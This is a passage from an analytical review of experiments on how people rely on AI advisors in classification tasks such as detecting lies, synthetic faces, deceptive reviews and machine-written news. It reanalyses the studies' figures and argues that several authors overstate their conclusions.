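The result for the best advisor therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew, which is that an accuracy figure doesn't change how people use an AI when it confirms what they expect. Participants might have relied on the advisor more if they had also learned that people usually get about 35% of these transcripts right, but no group received that information. The experiment also had no advisor that was clearly better than people expected, so it can't show whether disclosing higher-than-expected accuracy would increase reliance.

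### True and false figures for a detector of synthetic faces

In an earlier experiment with such an advisor, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people whether pictures of faces were photographs or computer-generated images (*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*). Each person judged 18 faces alone and 18 with help from an AI. Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. The generated faces came from programs published between 2017 and 2021, so the accuracy figures may not apply to newer images.

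In the disclosure part of the study, the AI's verdict appeared above each face from the start. Some people used a real detector that was right 60% of the time. Others saw made-up verdicts that the researchers had set to be right 90% of the time. A sentence above the image gave the true accuracy, a false one or none. Each combination had about 50 participants.

| True accuracy | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | People's accuracy |
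|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | none | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that people trust an AI more when they know how well it performs, but their table supports a weaker claim. Stating an accuracy of 60% made almost no difference to agreement compared with giving no figure, whether or not the 60% was true. Stating 90% raised agreement by three or four points compared with stating 60%. The paper doesn't report significance tests, but the spread of individual results implies a margin of error of about ±6 points for the weaker detector and ±4.5 for the stronger one. Each effect, and even the average of the two, could therefore be due to chance.

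These numbers measure how often people agreed with the AI, not how often it changed their answers, because people saw its verdict before answering. This affects another of the paper's conclusions, that people can sense an AI's accuracy without being given a figure. As evidence, Boyd and colleagues report that people agreed with the 90% accurate system on 62.8% of images and with a 10% accurate system on 47.6%. Much of that gap would appear even if everyone ignored the AI. A person who is right 56% of the time would agree by coincidence with the 90% system on about 55% of images (0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 44%) and with the 10% system on about 45%, which accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points.

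The clearest result is that people made little use of a very accurate AI. Participants who knew it was right 90% of the time classified only 65% of the images correctly, though they would have reached 90% by copying its every verdict. One reason may be that they had to mark the parts of each face behind their answer. Someone who simply trusts the AI has nothing to mark, so the task may have pushed people toward their own judgment.

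### Stated accuracy for deceptive reviews

Stating the classifier's accuracy had a much larger effect in an older experiment with hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers label 20 reviews each as genuine or deceptive, with 80 workers per group. The classifier, a simple statistical model that weighted individual words, was right 87% of the time. As in the experiment with faces, people saw the verdict together with the case.

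Workers without help scored 51.1%. Those who saw the classifier's prediction scored 61.9%, and those who were also told that it was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%. Disclosing the accuracy added almost 13 points, compared with two for the 90%-accurate face detector and none for the 60%-accurate lie detector. Workers still scored below the 87% they would have reached by always following the classifier.

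The effect may have been large because 87% was well above what people expected of the classifier, although nobody measured those expectations. These workers also seem to have been less sure of themselves, which would give them more reason to act on a high accuracy figure for the AI. When they estimated how many of their 20 answers were right, choosing from ranges such as 6 to 10, 40% chose a range that was too low and only about 18% chose one that was too high. These figures include people who had help from the classifier, so they don't show how people rated their unaided ability.

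Lai and Tan also gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50% for the same classifier. Reliance fell somewhat as the figure went down, but even people told 50% followed the verdicts more than people given no figure. A classifier that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so part of the true figure's effect must have come from the mere presence of a number. People also followed the verdicts more often when the researchers highlighted random words in the review, as if those words had mattered to the classifier, than when they saw the verdicts alone.

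The effect of the 50% figure disappeared when the researchers added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times". People who saw this wording did about as well as people who saw no figure, and followed the verdicts about as often. The count seems to make it easier to see that 50% accuracy is poor.

This could help explain why low figures reduced reliance on the game-show advisors. Participants in that study read both a count and a percentage, and the count referred to the five transcripts they had just judged. Money may also have mattered, since a correct answer could earn them three dollars, while Lai and Tan paid a bonus of two cents per review. The accuracy of 20% was also much lower than any figure Lai and Tan tried. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show people the same low figure for the same advisor, either as a count or as a percentage, and pay them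 the same amount for a correct answer.

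## Experiments on requesting a verdict and making accusations

Participants who read the game-show transcripts couldn't hurt anyone by guessing wrong. Outside the experiment, calling an honest speaker a liar harms the speaker and may damage the accuser's reputation. Believing a lie can also do harm, but it doesn't involve accusing anybody. A careful person therefore needs stronger evidence to call a statement deceptive than to call it truthful.

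How much stronger depends on how she compares the two mistakes. If she considers a false accusation *k* times as bad as a missed lie, she should accuse only when

chance that the statement is a lie > *k* / (*k* + 1).

The threshold is 50% if a false accusation is as bad as a missed lie, 67% if it is twice as bad, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. So she can reject an AI's accusation even if she accepts that the AI spots lies better than she does.

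### A lie detector for weekend plans

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how people use a lie detector when an accusation costs the accused person money. They asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the next weekend, and then something they did not plan to do. Each person could earn £2 if a reader believed the false statement. Quality checks left 1,536 statements, half of them false.

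The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify the statements. It correctly classified 66.9% of the statements it hadn't seen in training. It detected 81% of the lies but recognized only 53% of the true statements, because it labeled nearly two thirds of all statements as lies. About 63% of its accusations were correct, so a judge who considered a false accusation twice as bad as a missed lie would be right not to act on its accusations.

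In May 2023, 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned 50 pence if they were right. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation put the author's bonus at risk. According to an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), an accusation reduced the author's payment by £2, whether or not the author had lied. The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510:

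- judges with no lie detector
- judges who saw its verdict automatically
- judges who could buy its verdict for five pence
- judges who could try to buy it, but then learned that it was unavailable and got their money back

The numbers of correct and false accusations in the table follow from the reported percentages, with 255 true and 255 false statements in each group.

| Group | Accusations | Correct | False | Accuracy |
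|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lie detector | 98 | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict unavailable | 118 | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Verdict for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Verdict shown to all | 155 | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Lie detector alone | 326 | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

Judges without the lie detector accused only 19% of the authors. Half of the statements were true, so accusing nobody would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the judges were. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they know false accusations do harm. They also cite truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every accusation cost an author money.

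Showing the verdict to everyone raised the accusation rate to 30%. Judges in that group caught 54 more lies than judges without the lie detector and made only three more false accusations. Chance could shift each of these counts by a dozen or so, but the extra accusations were clearly more accurate than those people made alone. Offering the verdict for sale raised the accusation rate about as much, to 32%, but most people in that group never saw a verdict, and the group was no more accurate than chance.

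Judges who were shown the verdict without having to request it accepted 87% of "true" verdicts, which cleared the author, but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. The payments suggest that rejecting the accusations was not under-reliance. A judge who followed a "lie" verdict, which was right 63% of the time, could expect to gain about 13 pence, while the author lost £2. Anyone who valued a stranger's pound at more than about seven pence of her own money should therefore have refused. Few judges can have made this calculation, especially since nobody told them how accurate the lie detector was. But they had reason to care about the author's loss, which an accuracy score leaves out.

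### What asking for the verdict changes

When judges could buy the verdict, 31% did. Those who bought it followed it 88% of the time, including 94% of "true" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts. They accused 58% of the authors they judged, while judges in the same group who didn't buy the verdict accused 20%.

One possible reason for this gap is that suspicious people are more likely to want a lie detector. This can be tested in the group that couldn't get the verdict, where 32% tried to buy it and then had to decide alone. They accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% for those who hadn't asked. The difference was not statistically significant, and von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who ask are not inherently more likely to accuse. The margin of error runs from about one point lower to 15 points higher for askers, so they may be somewhat more suspicious, but this can explain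 only a small part of the gap.

Among the people in the two groups who asked for the verdict, seeing it raised the accusation rate from 28% to 58%. This difference is the effect of the verdict itself, because they had all read the same instructions and chance determined who received the verdict.

It is harder to tell whether asking makes people follow a verdict more closely. Buyers accepted 85% of "lie" verdicts, twice the rate among judges who saw the verdict automatically. But that second group included people who would never have asked. Suppose that 31% of them would have bought the verdict and followed it exactly as the buyers did, and that the rest ignored it and accused 20% of authors whatever it was. The accusation rate after a "lie" verdict would then be

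0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%,

which is what the researchers measured. After a "true" verdict, the same assumptions give 15%, close to the measured 13%.

Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that people who wouldn't have asked for the verdict ignore it, and that actively choosing a verdict makes people accuse more. The calculation doesn't support the second conclusion. If the same people follow the verdict whether or not they ask for it, asking identifies them but has no effect of its own. Alternatively, everyone may respond moderately to a verdict they didn't request, and requesting or paying for it may make people more committed to it. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't identify which of the judges who saw the verdict automatically would have asked for it. Researchers could test this by asking everyone whether they want the verdict and then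 showing it to a random half of those who decline.

Von Schenk and colleagues describe the low demand as algorithm aversion, but judges couldn't consult a human advisor instead, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred one. The price also gave some judges a reason to decline. The verdict cost five pence, for a chance to win 50. It was therefore worth buying only if a judge expected the lie detector to be more than ten percentage points more accurate than she was, and it was of no use to a judge who wasn't prepared to accuse anybody.

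The judges' beliefs fit this reasoning fairly well. People were more likely to ask for a verdict if they thought the lie detector was better than the average person or better than they were, and less likely if they thought it made many false accusations. Neither their estimates of its overall accuracy nor how guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation predicted asking. Von Schenk and colleagues explain the accuracy result by saying that people who thought the lie detector was accurate also thought they could outperform it. But on the scale they describe, the correlation they cite means the opposite. The judges answered all these questions after making their judgments, so some who bought a verdict may have been justifying the purchase.

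### Warnings before and after a video

Judges who bought a verdict had already read the statement, so timing might matter less to people who want advice than to people who get it without asking. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, studied unrequested advice using videos from Golden Balls, a British television show broadcast from 2007 to 2009.

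In the show's last round, two contestants compete for a prize that averaged over £13,000. Each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk for about 20 seconds before choosing, and almost all of them promise to split. In the 430 cases that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, 46% of contestants stole.

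In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 of these conversations and estimated the chance that a particular contestant would steal. They were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as someone who believed every contestant. An algorithm trained on 302 of the contestants classified 65.6% of the others correctly. It used the contestants' facial expressions, words and voices, along with their age and the size of the prize.

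The second experiment tested warnings. All 597 participants watched the same 20 videos. Two groups also saw flags on four of them, two for contestants the algorithm rated very likely to steal and two for those it rated very likely to split. One group saw each flag before the video, and the other saw it after watching the video and thinking about their guess. Three of the four flags were right, although participants didn't know this. The researchers varied which videos carried flags, so they could compare reactions to the same contestants.

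| | No flags | Flag before video | Flag after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "split" flags | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" flags | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "split" flags | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "steal" flags | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

Viewers who saw a "steal" flag before the video were right about 20 percentage points more often than viewers who saw no flags. When the flag came after the video, the gain was about six points and not statistically significant. The "split" flags did not clearly affect accuracy in these simple comparisons, perhaps because viewers already tended to trust those contestants.

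The viewers who saw flags first didn't rely on them too much on average. Across contestants outside its training data, the algorithm was right for 64% of those it would flag as likely to steal and 79% of those it would flag as likely to split. Someone who knew only the flag should therefore estimate a 64% chance of stealing after a "steal" flag and a 21% chance after a "split" flag. The early-flag group's estimates of 65% and 27% were close to this, but the late-flag group adjusted its estimates far too little.

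Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A viewer who expects a thief may notice a nervous glance. Once viewers have decided to trust the contestant, they look for reasons to dismiss the flag. Participants' explanations fit this account. For flagged videos, 17% of the early-flag group said they relied only on their own judgment, compared with 40% of the late-flag group.

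Other explanations fit the results less well. Both groups estimated that about 60% of the flags were right, so the late-flag group didn't simply consider the algorithm worse. Both groups also spent about the same time on each video, so an early flag probably didn't work by letting people stop paying attention. But the experiment doesn't show which of two versions of the researchers' own explanation is right. An early flag may change what people see in the video, or people may just dislike revising an answer once they have one.

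Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies. Advice had a clear effect in the nine that presented it before people formed a judgment, and little effect in the four that presented it afterward. The studies cover topics from drug insurance to restaurant inspections and measure reliance in different ways, so this pattern is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

Unlike the people who judged weekend plans, the early-flag viewers readily accepted accusations. "Steal" flags moved their estimates by 21 points and "split" flags by 11. This may be because a viewer's guess could not harm a contestant whose game had ended years earlier. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

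### Confident accusations from a fictitious AI

Loconte and colleagues used their fictitious AI to test whether a highly confident lie detector might persuade people who hesitate to accuse. They concluded that, surprisingly, people reject the AI's accusations more when its confidence is higher.

Each participant read ten statements, along with a possible motive for lying, such as a larger insurance payment. A slider showed the AI's judgment of each statement on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The distance from zero represented the AI's confidence, which the researchers divided into five levels from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants gave their own judgments on the same scale. They knew whether their AI was right 54% or 89% of the time.

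Loconte and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was from the AI's. When the 54% AI gave a very confident "lie" verdict, people's answers were on average 39.5 points closer to "true" than the AI's. For the 89% AI, the difference was 26.4 points. After indecisive "lie" verdicts, the differences were only six and eight points, respectively.

This measure makes rejection look more common than it was, because a verdict of −45 leaves much more room for disagreement than a verdict of −5. Someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider at zero would be 45 points from the first and five from the second. The distance would also grow with more extreme verdicts for someone who always moved halfway toward the AI. People's final answers are more informative, and they can be estimated by adding the average distance to the middle of each confidence range.

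| AI's confidence | "Lie" verdict, 54% AI | "Lie" verdict, 89% AI | "True" verdict, 54% AI | "True" verdict, 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive (about 5) | +1 | +3 | +11 | +13 |
| Poorly confident (about 15) | +1 | −3 | +15 | +19 |
| Moderately confident (about 25) | −3 | −10 | +14 | +21 |
| Confident (about 35) | −7 | −9 | +22 | +26 |
| Very confident (about 45) | −6 | −19 | +22 | +30 |

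People moved toward "lie" as the 89% AI became more confident in its accusations, from an average of +3 to −19. They moved a similar distance toward "true" as it became more confident that a statement was true. With the 54% AI, they moved less in both directions. The table suggests that people generally lean toward belief and partly follow the AI's confidence, and that they don't especially resist confident accusations.

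The medians also suggest that people often softened a very confident accusation but mostly did not overturn it. For these accusations, the median distance between people's answers and the AI's verdict was 31 points for the 54% AI and 20 points for the 89% AI. Since these verdicts were all −40 or lower, at least half of the answers in both groups stayed on the "lie" side.

In this experiment, the researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. Participants couldn't have known this, but it was hardly a mistake to give little weight to the confidence of an AI that was right 54% of the time.

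The effect on joint accuracy is clearer. Loconte and colleagues measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie, which is 0.5 for guessing. The 89% AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. The 54% AI scored 0.54 alone and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which people who could overrule or adjust a classifier's verdicts reduced its accuracy from 69% to about chance.

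Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to give answers further from its verdicts. This fits the overconfidence that Bhattacharya and colleagues found with the game-show transcripts, although participants reported this belief after the task.

### Whether the two lie-detection studies conflict

Von Schenk and colleagues found that a lie detector leads people to accuse more, while Loconte and colleagues found that people resist its accusations. The same people can do both. Judges who automatically saw the verdict on weekend plans rejected 60% of the "lie" verdicts, yet their accusation rate was 11 points higher than that of judges without a lie detector. Loconte and colleagues had no group without an AI, so their experiment can't show whether the AI's verdicts made people accuse more or less than they would have alone.

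The results of Loconte and colleagues contrast most clearly with the behavior of judges who bought a verdict, who accepted 85% of its accusations. Every participant in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues saw the AI's judgment, so the sample mixed people who would have asked for it with people who would have ignored it. The answer format also matters. With two buttons, a judge who is 55% sure that a statement is a lie has to choose between accusing and not accusing. On a slider, she can answer −5, which counts as a large deviation from a confident accusation.

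Incentives can't easily explain the difference. Loconte and colleagues paid nothing extra for accuracy and mentioned no harm to the authors, so their participants had less reason to avoid accusations than the judges of weekend plans did. The researchers expect that people would have been more reluctant to accuse if accusations had carried consequences.

They also suggest that information about accuracy and confidence discourages people from blindly following accusations. Their experiment doesn't test this because everyone received that information. The comparison they did make is partly evidence against it, since people stayed closer to the AI's accusations when they knew it was right 89% of the time.

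### Advice by default or on demand

In the experiment on weekend plans, each judge saw only one statement, so requests for a verdict only distinguished the judges who asked from those who didn't. When a person judges many cases, her requests also distinguish the cases she finds hard from those she finds easy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of photographs that showed either the same man or two different men. An AI classified 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

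In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. The AI's verdict appeared automatically for half the pairs, and people could press a key to reveal it for the other half. They did so for 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

This result combines two opposite effects, because when people didn't ask for the AI's verdict, they missed some corrections but also avoided being misled by its mistakes. People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when they saw it automatically, probably because they asked about pairs that left them unsure. As with weekend plans, this doesn't prove that asking makes people more trusting, because they didn't choose the pairs at random.

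The next experiment shows that asking can also be a sign of distrust. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict, and on half of the pairs they could also request the AI's score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it on 12.6% of those pairs. This time they agreed with the AI less often when they asked, and they were also less accurate. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request a verdict when they doubt themselves and further details when they doubt the verdict. Designers therefore need to know what people are requesting before they can use the number of requests to judge how much people rely on the AI.

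In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone and then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer. They switched in 43.6% of these disagreements. The reported percentages give a fuller picture for every thousand pairs:

- People were right about 883 pairs before seeing any verdict.
- The AI contradicted them on about 154 pairs. It was right about 98 of these, and they were right about the other 56.
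- They accepted about 58 of the 98 correct verdicts and 9 of the 56 wrong ones.
- They ended with about 932 correct answers, compared with 925 for the AI alone.

They were much better at choosing which advice to accept than people usually are at detecting lies, but their final accuracy was not significantly higher than on pairs where they saw the verdict from the start. The method also gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake, which happened in about 19 of every thousand pairs.

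The face-matching results qualify the recommendation to show warnings early. Viewers of Golden Balls were right only slightly more than half the time, so their accuracy suffered a lot when they stuck to their first impression and ignored a late flag. People who matched faces were right 88% of the time on their own. Their first impressions kept them from following most of the AI's mistakes, and getting the advice late did little harm to their accuracy.

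## Experiments that compare AI advisors with human advisors

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could choose only between an AI and themselves. To detect algorithm aversion or appreciation, researchers also have to offer a human advisor who is as good as the AI.

### Choosing between equally accurate delegates

For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland in the autumn of 2021 to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favorite subject and how many of their friends weren't going to college. Before each of four sets of five students, they chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or from a participant in an earlier study. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had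 selected the predictions so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles.

For 108 participants, the prediction they received counted as their own answer, so they delegated completely. They picked the model in 66% of their choices. The other 184 could adjust the prediction before submitting it and picked the model 7 percentage points more often.

So even people who gave up all control preferred the algorithm. But the two delegates were equally accurate, so a slight preference could decide the choice, and the 66% doesn't show how much accuracy people would have given up to get the delegate they preferred. Participants also couldn't decide alone, so the result doesn't show how willing they were to delegate at all. The descriptions may also have favored the algorithm, since the instructions said that thoughtful analysts had developed it, while the human delegate was an anonymous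 stranger.

The effect of being able to adjust the prediction is less certain. The reported *p*-value of 0.01 is about what one gets by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each person made four of them, and the difference came largely from people who chose the model every time. The two groups also differed in that people who could adjust the predictions knew that 40% of the time they would get the delegate they hadn't chosen. The researchers arranged this to see whether people use advice differently when they have asked for it.

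Adjusting made the predictions less accurate, but people who could adjust them felt more confident in them, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. Participants stayed closer to the model's predictions than to the other person's, although the two were nearly identical. They were also less likely to change predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them less when they did. Participants had no way of seeing the errors. If a student does much better than her profile suggests, the prediction will be badly wrong and still look reasonable.

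This experiment is only indirect evidence about classification, because participants estimated a rank. Someone who changes a prediction from 60 to 65 keeps most of what the model contributed, but a moderator who disagrees with a verdict of "fake" has to overrule it completely. Allowing people to intervene could therefore do more harm in classification.

### The same advice from people or from an AI

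People who prefer one advisor don't necessarily follow its advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, therefore gave people identical advice and varied only whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human source. American participants matched paintings to art periods, recognized cities from photographs, judged whether online comments were sarcastic, or judged whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. Each task had between 94 and 147 participants and 32 cases with two possible answers.

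Participants marked each answer on a slider that ran from "definitely" one category to "definitely" the other. They then saw the advice and could move the slider. A small icon of a person or a computer showed where the advice supposedly came from, and both groups read that it was 80% accurate. In fact, all the advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random variation added.

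| Task | Changed answer, human label | Changed answer, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label | Expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art periods | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | people |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | AI |

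These percentages are the shares of all answers in which the person moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. They include cases where the person only became more certain of the category she had already chosen, so they are not switch rates. Among people who moved the slider, the label did not significantly affect how far they moved it. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that the source affects only the first decision.

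The gaps of about six points are fairly small. If individual rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, each gap would have a margin of error of six to eight points, so no single gap would be reliable evidence of a difference. The four gaps are more convincing together because they all match what participants expected. They used the AI's advice more often in the three tasks where they thought an AI would outperform the average person, and human advice more often for sarcasm, where they thought the opposite.

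People who believed more strongly in their own advisor's superiority were also more likely to change an answer, with about 28% higher odds for each standard deviation of belief. Confidence in the first answer mattered more, with each additional standard deviation associated with about 44% lower odds of a change.

The evidence for the role of beliefs is also weaker than the main results suggest. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the art task and described the same advice as 65% or 95% accurate, people's beliefs about AI and humans made no difference at 65%, and the estimated effect at 95% was in the opposite direction. People may have less reason to rely on their general opinion of AI when the stated accuracy is very high or low. That wouldn't explain the reversal at 95%, which may be due to chance.

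The researchers also asked 37 dermatologists whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. This time the advice came from a real AI model that was right 83.3% of the time, again labeled as either human or AI. The dermatologists changed 29.8% of their answers with the human label and 29.7% with the AI label, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed even a ten-point gap. The human advisor was also a stranger, whereas dermatologists would normally ask a colleague they know.

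### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

People trained to make life-and-death decisions might treat AI advice differently. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of algorithm aversion, although the crew preferred their own judgment, not a human advisor's.

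One experiment included both AI and human advisors. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to check the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, some of which were obscured. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries.

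Kahn and colleagues independently varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the advisor had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They call the last feature high or low confidence, though it describes the advisor's preparation, not how sure the advisor was about a particular aircraft.

| Share of answers changed | AI | Human analyst | Well tested | Still being tested |
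|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Young public | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Neither group followed the AI significantly more than the human analyst. The margins of error are about two percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large gap. Kahn and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant in the full survey of 9,000 adults, from which they selected the 702.

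The switch rates in the table are uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. The difference is unexplained. Counting only the trials where people disagreed with the advice would roughly double the rates, since the advice was right or wrong at random and people would have disagreed with it about half of the time. But the number of answers listed with the higher rates matches all the trials with advice.

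Cadets followed advisors described as well tested almost twice as often as those described as still being tested, while the public made no clear distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. Relying more on an advisor described as well tested is sensible, but in this experiment those advisors were wrong as often as the others, so doing so couldn't make the cadets more accurate.

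Kahn and colleagues also report that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials and cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, which agrees with the paper's regression. The cadets were harder to mislead, but this may be due more to their skill than to their attitude to AI. In practice rounds without time pressure, they classified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to accept advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

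The paper seems to overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. It reports that they did so in about 45% of the easier trials, and concludes that both groups made this mistake far more often than they followed wrong advice. But only about half of the trials had correct advice, and a person who was guessing would already agree with it half of the time. Correct advice could therefore contradict a guesser in only about 25% of trials, and a skilled cadet in fewer. The 45% seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed, which isn't aversion to AI advice.

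### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

The human advisors in these experiments were mostly anonymous people with no special qualifications. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) compares an AI with two kinds of human advisor in a study of machine-written news. It covers 220 students at Osaka University.

Each student read 30 Japanese news articles. Ten were entirely human-written, ten came entirely from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ten began with human text and continued with text from GPT-2. For each article, students estimated how much of it a human had written, from 0% to 100%. They then received another estimate as advice and gave a final answer. The AI's estimates came from GPT-4, which students knew as ChatGPT. The table shows the average weight on advice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

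| Source of advice | When | Students | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 and 2024 | 45 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023 and 2024 | 42 | 0.326 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 0.505 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 0.551 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 0.322 |

In both periods, students gave much more weight to advice from ChatGPT than to advice from other students. They also gave much more weight to advice from linguists than to advice from other students, so people can rely on a human advisor nearly as much as on an AI if they consider her an expert.

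The quality of the advice explains little of this preference. ChatGPT's estimates were off by an average of 27.9 percentage points, and those of students in the same session by 28.1. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 39.7 points. The eleven linguists were off by an average of 30.8 points but, unlike the students, weren't paid for accuracy. The participants saw none of these figures.

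Students who received ChatGPT's advice in the first period reduced their average error by 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 for those who received advice from other students. This is probably because students used ChatGPT's advice more. They moved 59% of the way toward its estimates but only 33% of the way toward their peers'. When two people make equally good estimates, their errors partly cancel out if one moves about halfway toward the other, so students gave up more of the benefit when the advice came from a peer. Fu and Hanaki attribute the extra improvement mainly to the better quality of ChatGPT's advice. But the difference in quality was about a quarter of a point, and by their own estimates it would account for only about a tenth of a point of the extra improvement.

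Whether people rely more on ChatGPT or on experts appears to depend on the year. Participants gave ChatGPT's advice more weight in 2023 and 2024 than they gave linguists' advice in 2025, but they gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than linguists' in 2025. Fu and Hanaki consider the comparison within 2025 cleaner and rank linguists first.

Fu and Hanaki offer two explanations for the drop in reliance on ChatGPT. One is the order of the questions. Students in the earlier sessions finished the task before saying whether they expected AI or humans to do better. In 2025 students answered this question first, which may have made them think about what the researchers were testing. Fu and Hanaki favor the other explanation, that students' views of AI changed over time. Students in 2025 used ChatGPT three days a week on average, up from 1.2 days in 2023.

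Neither explanation fits all the results. Reliance on ChatGPT was higher in October 2024 than in November 2023, although the question came last both times. It then fell in 2025 while students' use of ChatGPT kept rising, so growing familiarity would have to raise reliance at first and lower it later. Students who used ChatGPT more often didn't give its advice more weight.

The reversal may also be partly or entirely due to chance. The tests behind the ranking appear to treat each student's 30 judgments as independent, which makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are. Fu and Hanaki's regressions account for repeated judgments by the same student. Their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.10 for linguists' lead of 0.05 over ChatGPT in 2025, and about 0.09 for ChatGPT's earlier lead of 0.04, so neither lead is clearly different from zero. Both lead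 fellow students by 0.18 or more, which is much too large a difference to be due to chance.

Participants in this study estimated a proportion, so the study didn't quite test classification. The difference could still matter for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a student first thinks that 70% of an article is human-written, and the advice is 30%. With the average weights from the first period, she would move to 46% if the advice came from ChatGPT and to 57% if it came from a fellow student. Only ChatGPT's advice would change her answer to whether the article was mostly human-written.

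### Harder questions and worse advice

People might also turn to algorithms when a task gets too hard for them. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested this in three experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then received advice that supposedly came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

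In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm about 11 percentage points more weight than the crowd on easy photographs and 14 points more on hard ones. In the second, where every participant received both kinds of advice, the gap was not distinguishable from zero on easy photographs but was again almost 4 points larger on hard ones. The increase was the same in the third experiment.

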